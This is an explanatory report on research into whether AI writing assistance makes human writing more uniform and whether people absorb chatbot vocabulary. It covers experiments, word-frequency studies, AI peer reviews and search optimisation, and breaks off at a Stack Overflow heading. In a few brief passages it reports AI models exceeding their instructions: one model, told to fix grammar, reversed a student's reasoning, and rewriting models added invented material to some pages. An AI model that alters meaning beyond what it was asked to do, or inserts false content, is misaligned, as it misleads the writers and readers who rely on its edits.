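People who did not use AI can also face the penalty, as the headline experiments show. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing chose its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The prize put the story under review. The author denies using AI, and the question was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Researchers can correct for detector errors when they estimate how many of a million pages are AI-made, but that correction can't establish who wrote a single story.

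## Does writing with AI make people's texts more alike?

Many people write partly with AI, asking a chatbot for an idea, accepting its ending for a sentence or having it polish a draft. In most experiments, texts written this way resemble one another more than texts written without AI. The average effect is small, and one large experiment found the opposite.

### How to measure similarity

Most of these experiments use embeddings, the kind of number lists that represented the meaning of chatbots' answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. Researchers usually compare two lists, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

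similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A · B means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a program used only two numbers, one for how much a text is about spices and one for how much it is about family. One lentil soup page gets (4, 3) and another gets (3, 4), so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A third page, all about the grandmother, gets (0, 5), so its similarity to the first is 15/25, or 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.

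Other measures count words. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by the total number, so "stir the soup, taste the soup, serve the soup" scores 5/9. The ratio measures variety within one text, which can rise while a group's texts become more alike. Researchers also train programs to identify who wrote a text. If a program becomes less accurate at telling two groups' texts apart once the groups use AI, their writing has probably converged.

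Each person's work can improve while the group's work becomes less varied. For example, four cooks might plan different soups that would score 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. If an AI assistant suggests the same cumin and lemon soup to all of them, and it scores 7, the average rises from 5.5 to 7 and nobody does worse. But variety is lost, and a diner who tastes only one bowl can't tell that the cooks now all make the same soup.

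### Stories with a borrowed idea

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found this pattern in fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone. The second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third for up to five ideas. Nobody could copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

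Stories by writers who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness covered things like whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier word-association test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, access to one idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. Stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so these shifts are about a tenth of that range, and a reader would be unlikely to notice them.

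The design probably encouraged similarity, because every idea on a given topic came from the same request to the same model, and writers could not reword that request. Stories could seem more novel while becoming more alike because each rater read only two per topic, so a twist that dozens of writers had used could still look new. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI but the stories as a whole are less varied.

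### Whose style people converge on

When writing converges, some people may have to change more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each only ever lived in one country. The participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

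The AI's first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and for festivals it was always Christmas. Participants accepted only 12% of all suggestions, but these supplied about half the text of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI shifted the Indians' writing further towards the Americans' unaided style than it shifted the Americans' writing towards the Indians', although both shifts were small. The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people, so these results look more certain than they are.

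A second test also showed convergence. A program trained to tell Indian essays from American ones was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails, which didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's nationality, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied with AI and reached the American level, so in this case richer individual texts made the two groups' writing more alike.

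Essays written with AI also lost some information. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an essay written with AI mentioned family gatherings and gifts, which would fit almost any festival. The evidence that AI changed what people chose to write about is weaker. Sushi appeared in three essays by Indians who used AI and in none by those who didn't, but the share of Indians who chose Christmas was nearly the same with or without AI.

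Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for the same convergence on a much larger scale. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing varied less from text to text in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. Variety in the abstracts had been falling since at least 2018, but it fell faster after the release. Changes in AI use helped to predict later changes in variety on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles. Because many other things changed in those years, the team also ran a controlled test in which three language models rewrote 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT.

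Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting made the texts' complexity 21% to 50% less varied, but when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their complexity became about 23% more varied.

They then tested whether rewriting hid who the author was. They trained programs to guess authors' traits from the original texts, then ran the programs on the rewritten versions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a program finds more of a group's members and mislabels fewer other people as members.

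| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |

Rewriting removed most of the programs' advantage over guessing when predicting age, and about two-fifths of it for the other three traits. The predictions for rewritten texts were also skewed, and the programs misclassified Republicans as Democrats more often than before. The programs were trained only on original texts, so they may have missed new clues in the rewritten ones. Agarwal's team avoided this problem by training separate programs on essays written with and without AI.

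In a separate opinion paper, Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing these signs could protect people from surveillance, and that a standard language can reduce bias against dialects. But the loss could also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as repetition and missing articles, from researchers who look for them in writing.

### The essay trial and the revised essays

In the studies so far, researchers decided how people could use the AI. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) let writers decide how to use it. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. The other 45 wrote without it.

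About half of the people with access used the AI lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The rest, the heavy users, had it write much of the text. Their essays were very similar to one another in meaning and differed from the essays people had written alone. The heavy users' essays were also 68.9% more likely than the control group's to stay neutral on the question. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

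People chose whether to use the AI heavily, so the rise in neutral essays among heavy users is not a purely randomised result. Suppose 40 of every 100 people have no firm view about money and happiness, and will write a neutral essay whatever tool they have. If 30 of those 40 let the AI do the writing, but only 20 of the other 60 do, then 60% of heavy users' essays will be neutral, compared with about 40% in the control group, a 50% increase that the AI did not cause. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any real effect.

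The same doubt applies to the similarity of heavy users' essays, but other research also suggests that texts vary less when AI writes them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

#### What AI did to 86 finished drafts

The second part of the research by Abdulhai and colleagues uses 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar. They could then compare each AI revision with the student's own, a comparison that does not depend on who chooses to use AI.

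The models changed the essays more than the students did and moved them in much the same direction, into a region of the embedding map where no human essay lay. The students' smaller changes took their essays in different directions. The map is only a rough guide because it reduces each embedding to two numbers, but counts of parts of speech also show a large difference. When the students revised, the share of pronouns, adjectives and other parts of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, so a student who had argued from experience could end up with an essay that hardly used the word "I". The models also used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

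Some edits changed the argument. One student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to fix the grammar, kept the conclusion but wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages, so the reason contradicted the conclusion.

This seems to conflict with the larger rewriting study, in which Sourati's team found that the models preserved meaning, with 87% of comparisons between a text and its rewritten version giving a similarity above 0.95. But a high similarity score is good evidence that two texts share a topic and weaker evidence that they make the same argument. Swapping "advantages" and "drawbacks" reverses a passage's claim but leaves its subject and most of its words unchanged, so its embedding may barely change.

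In the revision study, the writers didn't see the AI's edits before the team measured them. A student who read the new version carefully might have restored the original reason. Agarwal's participants ignored most of the suggestions they saw, but a writer who has asked for a whole revised draft has much more to check.

### When AI ideas add variety

The main contrary result comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 844 volunteers from 48 countries saw a set of example ideas, then suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. In the control group, the examples came from earlier participants in the same chain of 20. In other groups, ChatGPT had supplied a few or many of the examples.

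Seeing many AI ideas made the group's answers more varied, whether or not the ideas were labelled as AI, but it did not make individual answers more creative. Without AI, people's ideas grew more alike, and the typical distance between them shrank by about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale with each new contribution. With many AI examples, the distance grew slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest the AI ideas interrupted people's tendency to copy one another.

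This is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's result because the two experiments compared AI with different things. Doshi and Hauser's control group worked alone, so each writer had a different starting point, while the people in Ashkinaze's control group were already becoming more alike. An AI idea can therefore make the first group's writing more similar and the second group's more varied. The participants also used AI differently. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an idea to build a story on, while Ashkinaze's volunteers saw AI ideas mixed in with others, as people do when they scroll through a feed.

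Real-world chains can be much longer than 20 people, and everyone in them may see the same popular AI ideas. There is little research on groups that mix people and AI in this way. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most earlier studies put a person in charge with AI as an assistant, and they rarely tested what happens when a person contributes one step to a process run mostly by AI.

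More varied instructions might also help. An opinion paper by Sourati and colleagues cites research in which a model used a more varied vocabulary when researchers asked it to write as different personas and adjusted the length of its answers. Sourati and colleagues doubt that this captures how much real people vary. When researchers asked one model for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its answer began with a remark about perhaps being unable to see the border. Personas like this would use different words, but many would be stereotypes, and real visually impaired people disagree with one another about immigration.

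### What the combined studies show

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, agree that working with AI makes people's output more alike, but disagree on how much. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The drop in diversity is large, but the estimate comes from only a few of the studies.

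A later meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, focused on similarity, using 61 results from 19 studies. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same studies, reports an increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted text would be more like the others than about 63% of unassisted texts are, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. This is the better estimate because it uses more evidence about similarity.

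The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, according to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. A small effect also appeared when essays and artworks published before AI tools became common were compared with those published afterwards. The meta-analysis included only studies that compared people using AI with people working alone, so it supports Doshi and Hauser's finding without contradicting Ashkinaze's. How much AI narrows writing in practice therefore depends partly on how much people would have copied one another without it.

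### After the tool is gone

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether these effects last by following 61 students for a week. On the first day, everyone worked without AI. For the next five days, 31 students used ChatGPT for two daily tasks, listing unusual uses for an object and solving a product design problem, while the other 30 worked without it. On the seventh day, nobody had ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey 30 days later, the researchers asked for creative uses for a sponge.

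The boost to creativity largely disappeared when people stopped using ChatGPT. On the sixth day, the ChatGPT group's total novelty score for unusual uses was 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the other group. A day later, without the tool, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, a gap that could have arisen by chance. But the former ChatGPT users' ideas remained more alike. The two groups had started with almost the same average similarity, 0.35 and 0.36, but in the follow-up it was 0.39 for those who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 for those who had not.

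If this result is right, a few days with a chatbot can leave people with less varied ideas and no lasting gain in creativity, but it is too early to rely on it. The follow-up had one short task, and because it was a survey, some students may have used ChatGPT without saying so. Everyone in the ChatGPT group had used the same model on the same problems, so they may have remembered similar answers or picked up a similar way of phrasing a list. The paper is also inconsistent: the text reports no difference in creativity between the groups at 30 days, but one of the tables shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead in novelty.

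De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect when they pooled studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI. They call this evidence preliminary because there were few such studies. The pool may include the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which case the two results are not fully independent. None of this shows what happens after years of use, when people may have learned from the tool, grown tired of its style or forgotten how they used to write.

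### Assistants that nobody tuned for a feed

The assistants in these experiments were general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not tools optimised for engagement on a feed, yet people's texts still became more alike. Preference tuning may have contributed, since it can make a model's answers more alike, but no experiment compared a tuned assistant with an untuned one. This research therefore supports the claim that AI assistance reduces variety, but provides no direct evidence that optimising for engagement does.

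Meta already has data from the AdLlama trial that could test whether training on clicks narrows writing more than training by imitation does. It could measure how similar the ads were within each group. The result could go either way, since ads might attract more clicks by following one winning formula or by standing out from other ads.

Ranking by engagement could also spread this similarity, even if the writing tools don't change. Doshi and Hauser's raters judged each story separately and preferred those by writers with access to AI ideas. A feed that ranks by engagement also scores stories mostly one at a time. Unless its engineers add a term for variety, it doesn't lower a story's rank for resembling many others that different people are reading. If clicks follow the same preferences as the ratings, which the experiment did not test, the feed would promote the more similar, AI-assisted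 stories and give other writers a reason to use AI.

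## Do people take over the models' language and methods as their own?

Accepting a chatbot's sentence changes only that text, but a writer's own language has changed if she later uses words typical of the chatbot without its help. Other people may then pick those words up from her. Methods and standards could spread in the same way, for instance if scientists came to judge papers by the points raised in AI-written reviews. This is hard to establish from written text, because a word someone pasted from a chatbot looks the same as one they learned from it.

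### Excess words

Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing actual deaths with the number that earlier years would lead them to expect. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words. They took 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024 and worked out what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. They then projected the share for 2024 from the trend between 2021 and 2022, which ChatGPT could hardly have affected because it came out at the end of November 2022. An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the formula:

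q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here q is the projected share for 2024 and p is the actual share in the year shown. A word found in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 has a projection of 13%. If 18% of abstracts in 2024 contain it, the excess is five percentage points. The "max" keeps the projection from falling below the 2022 level, because a lower projection for a word that was already declining would exaggerate its recovery.

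The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. If AI accounts for the whole excess, authors used it on at least 5.2% of abstracts. "Delves" was much rarer but appeared 28 times as often as projected. By combining many such words, the team estimated that authors used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The kind of word also changed. In 2021, during the Covid pandemic, 190 words exceeded the team's threshold, and nearly all of them concerned the subject of the research, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, and nearly all were style words, such as "intricate" and "notably". No scientific discovery explains why so many researchers started using words like "showcasing", whereas the pandemic explains the use of "remdesivir".

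Kobak and his co-authors acknowledge that their method can't separate direct use of AI from people adopting its words, though they expect adoption to be much smaller and slower. If they are wrong, 13.5% is not a true minimum for AI use, because some of the excess would come from people who wrote without it. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. The estimate was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, but native English speakers may use AI just as much and be better at deleting its odder words.

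The rise has continued, and it extends beyond abstracts and beyond English. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found "underscores" in 0.8% of articles from the publisher MDPI in 2021 and in 22.8% in 2025. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with news writing from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became 15.1% more common on average, while similar ordinary words became 4.5% less common. But the AI words declined in eight of the 34 languages.

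It is not clear why models favour these words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) examined 21 of them and found mixed evidence that training on human ratings contributes. So the models' preference for these words, including "delve", can't be confidently attributed to optimising for approval.

### Forty-four years of CHI papers

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The papers have become much harder to read. The typical paper's score on the Flesch scale, where a lower score means longer words and sentences, fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026, a much larger drop than in the previous four decades.

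Kosch's team concludes that AI accelerated this change but did not start it. The estimated turning point for most measures of word choice is 2021 or 2022, whereas the 2024 conference was the first whose authors could have used widely available AI tools. This timing supports the view that AI did not start the change, but most of the change came later. Reading ease fell by 4 points between 2020 and 2023 and by almost 10 between 2023 and 2026. A measure of how varied each paper's vocabulary is fell from 93.6 to 91.8 in the first period, then rose to 128.9 in the second. AI may not be responsible for all of the later change, because the conference has grown from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, bringing in new authors and subjects.

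The team also argues that CHI prose has not become homogenised, partly because vocabulary is now more varied. But this measures variety within each paper, which can rise while papers grow more alike, as happened with the Indian and American essays. A better test is the share of four-word phrases that occur in more than one paper. In equal-sized samples from each year, this share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% in the 2010s, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. Phrasing therefore converged slightly, but this began before the tools and doesn't seem to have lasted.

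### Podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words typical of ChatGPT, because people can't paste a word into a spontaneous conversation. To identify these words, they asked GPT models to polish thousands of texts from before ChatGPT and counted which words the models added most. Their study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, has since been extended to April 2026.

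The team used a synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They combined words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do into a weighted mix whose frequency tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the difference in frequency between "delve" and this mix after the release.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Latest months |
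|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | – |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was largest where speakers were most likely to have read AI-edited prose. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so, while two others clearly became less common. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected level.

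A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar but weaker pattern when it compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words linked to AI, 14 became more common, five of them by a statistically significant amount, while synonyms such as "explore" and "examine" were about as likely to fall as to rise. "Delve" rose by 47%, but from only about three uses per million words, too few to rule out chance. "Realm", another supposed sign of AI, became significantly less common. "Align" may have risen only because people now talk about aligning AI with human values.

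#### Were the words already rising?

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were becoming more common before ChatGPT. The models may have picked up a fashion and amplified it. The synthetic control partly answers this objection, because the mix of comparison words has to match each word's earlier trend. Yakura's team also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out at each of 28 earlier dates, and found almost no change in the use of words typical of ChatGPT. A fashion that sped up in late 2022 for some other reason could still produce the same result, but only if it involved the same words that GPT models add to texts.

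#### Were the speakers reading from AI-written scripts?

Yakura and colleagues found the same rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but academics often read from notes, and AI may have written some of those, which is a serious problem for this evidence. For podcasts, the team kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, then used a program trained to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio. Its classifications matched those of human listeners about 90% of the time, so some scripted material probably remains, along with questions that hosts prepared in advance.

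Use of the word "underscore" in CHI papers rose about tenfold between 2022 and 2026, but in science and technology podcasts it clearly fell after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that the podcasts are not simply scientific prose read aloud. Much of the word's rise in writing therefore probably comes from people using AI to write, not from a change in how they speak. Anderson's team draws the same conclusion because, overall, the increases in speech are much smaller than the spikes in scientific abstracts.

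#### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues also tested in an experiment whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's choice of words. The 496 participants played a game in which they had to pick the picture a chatbot was describing. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. When participants then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time.

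After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, participants described new pictures for an imagined human partner, with no chatbot present. They still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Each person saw a randomly chosen word, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But three minutes is a short time, and everyone already knew both "mug" and "cup". According to earlier research that the team cites, people also borrow words from one another in conversation to a similar extent. A popular chatbot, however, repeats its patterns of wording in conversations with hundreds of millions of people.

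### When a word gives the writer away

Some of these words soon became less common again. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted to the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2024. The use of "delve", "intricate" and "realm" began to fall in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named such words as signs of ChatGPT. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, kept rising, presumably because the word is too common to raise suspicion.

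Another explanation is that the models changed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Yakura's team found that later models use "delve" much less. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline started too early for this to explain it, and that a new model would have affected published abstracts only after a delay. Both causes probably contributed to the later decline. At CHI, the rate of "delve" rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and had fallen to 0.06 by 2026.

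Speech gives better evidence that people avoid the word deliberately. If speakers had just stopped hearing "delve" from chatbots, its use should have drifted back to the expected level. In the general sample of podcasts, it fell to 35% below that level, with a wide margin of error (7% to 57%). People who had always said "delve" may have dropped it to avoid sounding like a machine.

Writers can avoid words associated with AI and still use it to write. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini revise abstracts while telling it not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing". It used those words less but didn't avoid them completely, and the rest of the text was still an AI revision. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors also tend to replace "delve" and "showcase" but leave "underscore", which sounds more acceptable in a scientific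 paper. The changes that last may therefore be the ones that go unnoticed. Geng and Trotta give the example of "is" and "are", which have slowly become less common in abstracts.

The change in vocabulary matters mainly because it shows that people can absorb something from a chatbot without noticing. Saying "showcase" more often is not itself a loss of knowledge. People may not absorb beliefs or standards as easily, since they may examine an opinion more carefully than a synonym.

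### What counts as a good paper

Scientific peer review is one of the few places where people write their standards down. Researchers list the strengths and weaknesses of each other's papers and give scores that help decide what gets published. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The company that makes the AI detector Pangram had estimated that AI wrote 21% of the conference's roughly 75,000 reviews, though this estimate has the usual weaknesses of AI detection.

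The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as human and one classed as AI-generated, so a difference in scores can't arise from AI reviewers having been given better papers. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7%, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. A gap of 0.3 points could still matter for papers near the acceptance threshold.

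Human and AI reviews differed more in their reasons than in their scores. Human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss the research's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, meaning whether others could repeat the work, and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. GPT-4o categorised the reviews' content, so some of these differences could reflect how it handles the two styles of review.

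The AI reviews' priorities weren't obviously worse. Reproducibility matters in science, and human reviewers may neglect it because checking is tedious. The loss is easier to see for relevance and clarity. A model can check whether a paper lists its settings, but a researcher in the field can better judge whether anyone needed the result, and a person who struggled to follow the paper has direct evidence that it was confusing.

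These results also don't show that researchers have adopted the models' standards as their own. A reviewer who hands the job to AI may keep the same opinions, much as heavy AI users in the essay trial submitted essays that didn't sound like them. The immediate effect is a change in the criteria for accepting papers. Over time, authors could learn to write for those criteria, and new researchers could form their idea of a good paper from the reviews they receive. Testing for that would require following human-written reviews over several years to see whether they also start to focus less on clarity and more on scalability.

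### Writing for AI search

Authors outside science already have a reason to write for AI readers. When someone asks an AI search engine a question, it reads several web pages and writes an answer that cites some of them. Generative engine optimisation means changing a page so that these systems are more likely to use or cite it. The owner of the recipe site, who once tested headlines on human visitors, could now test her lentil soup page on a chatbot.

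Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many site owners do this repeatedly. They used pages on six kinds of subject: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. Each of 20 rounds had the same steps:

1. A Gemini model ranked the five to ten pages that competed to answer each question.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, quotations and readability, and picked the five that best predicted success.
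3. A GPT model rewrote about 29% of the other pages to be more like the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts.
4. In every fifth round, a Claude model scored the pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The ranking is a fairly good proxy for visibility in AI answers. When the team had Gemini write answers with citations, a page it cited had ranked above one it didn't cite about 85% of the time.

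Over the 20 rounds, the correlation between resembling the winners and quality weakened in all six subjects. It fell by an average of 0.068 on a scale from −1 to 1, with the smallest drop for books (0.018) and the largest for general web questions (0.107). The drops were modest, and the correlation was still positive in all six subjects at the end.

Unlike most research on AI-made content, the simulation also included a control, in which the same model rewrote pages towards randomly chosen features instead of optimising them for rank. For retail and debates, the correlation hardly changed or rose slightly in the control, but fell by 0.047 and 0.065 in the main version. For news, it fell by 0.036 in the control and 0.104 in the main version. Most of the drift therefore came from optimising for rank, not from AI rewriting itself. The simulation optimised pages for a model's ranking rather than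 human clicks, but the same logic applies to engagement.

However, the pages themselves did not get clearly worse. Average quality hardly changed in several subjects and rose in retail. The simulation's full name is "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation", but the pages did not become much more alike. In terms of Goodhart's law, optimising for the measure made it less informative but not yet harmful.

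Small errors could still build up. An AI audit found invented material in 3.4% of the rewrites it checked. If that rate applied to every rewrite, a page rewritten six times would have about a 19% chance of picking up at least one invention. The page's human owner might catch a false cooking time, but she might also approve the rewrite without reading it closely.

Unlike the simulated site owners, real ones would also plan ahead and watch their rivals, and they would see the ranking less clearly. The companies that run AI search would change their models in response. The AI judge's quality scores are also an imperfect measure, although they correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58).

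### Better moves in Go

Professional players of the board game Go have learned from AI for longer than most people, and their play became better and more original. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Other superhuman programs followed within about a year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all.

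The researchers measured the quality of play with KataGo, another superhuman Go program, by comparing a player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. Human play had improved comparatively little over 66 years, but it improved sharply after 2016 and 2017.

They measured novelty by finding the point where each game first departed from every earlier game in the records. This point should come later as the records grow, because more sequences have already appeared. After the superhuman programs arrived, it began to come earlier than that trend would predict. New moves also improved relative to familiar ones. Before AI, a move that broke with all earlier games scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar move in comparable circumstances. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though familiar moves had improved as well.

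Shin's team gives several reasons to think players learned more than how to copy the programs' moves, though memorisation could explain some of this. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's first choice also improved. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games have reached positions that are not in the records, so players could not have memorised them. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move the program would not have chosen.

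The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so other changes in training could have helped. The ratings came from a Go program, so "better" here means better by a machine's estimate. That is a reasonable standard in Go, because programs like KataGo beat the best humans.

#### Why writing is different

Go players can test what they copy from programs because every game has a winner. A player who copies a bad move, or copies a good one without understanding it, will tend to lose, and can review the game to find the mistake. Go programs were also trained to win, which is the goal of the people who study them. Language models are trained to predict text and then to produce responses that raters prefer, and neither is quite what a writer or reader wants. A writer who chooses "delve" over "explore" also gets no clear result like a lost game, so only fashion corrects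 the choice.

Competition in Go also works against uniformity. If every professional plays the same opening, opponents can prepare for it, so each player has a reason to find something new. People who write papers and web pages often have the opposite incentive. A reviewer may trust a paper that reads like other good papers, and site owners who want a higher rank may copy features of the top-ranked pages, as the CHASE simulation had them do.

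Success is easier to measure in programming than in prose, but harder than in the game of Go. Code either runs or fails, but a test can't show whether a library (a package of ready-made code) will still be maintained in five years. A coding assistant may tend to suggest languages and libraries that were common in its training data. If programmers accept these suggestions, those tools become more common still, and a better new one could struggle to find users. But an assistant could also encourage programmers to leave the language they know by making an unfamiliar one easy to use. A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some programmers, chosen at random, an assistant for a few months, then comparing the tools they and the other programmers choose for a new project without it.

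## Is shared human knowledge shrinking or growing?

Some parts of shared human knowledge are shrinking while others grow, and optimising for engagement explains little of either change. Programmers can now ask a chatbot for help in private, and they have posted far fewer questions since ChatGPT's release on Stack Overflow, a public website where they answer one another's questions. Over the same years, scientists have published more papers, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century.

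### What a visit is worth

Henner's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), an essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation (the nonprofit that hosts the site), explains why Wikipedia needs visitors even though it gives its articles away. Visitors see the banners that ask for donations. Some notice a mistake, click "edit" and become contributors. Editors also keep going partly because they can see that people read their work.

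An AI answer can weaken all of this while spreading the knowledge further. Suppose 1,000 people a month search for why lentils stay hard and land on a Wikipedia article, and one of them corrects something. Then the search engine starts writing its own short answer from the article, and 600 of them read only that. Everyone still learns about the lentils, perhaps faster, but at the same rate the article gets a correction only every two and a half months, and 600 fewer people a month see the donation banner.

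People have never had a strong incentive to contribute to shared knowledge. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. Fixing it helps her, while writing it up on a public forum mostly helps other people. If AI fixes the bug, she may never understand it well enough to write anything. The theory of knowledge collapse starts from this substitution of a private answer for a public one. It can happen whether or not anyone tuned the AI for engagement, and it happens more if the AI's answers are good.

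### Stack Overflow

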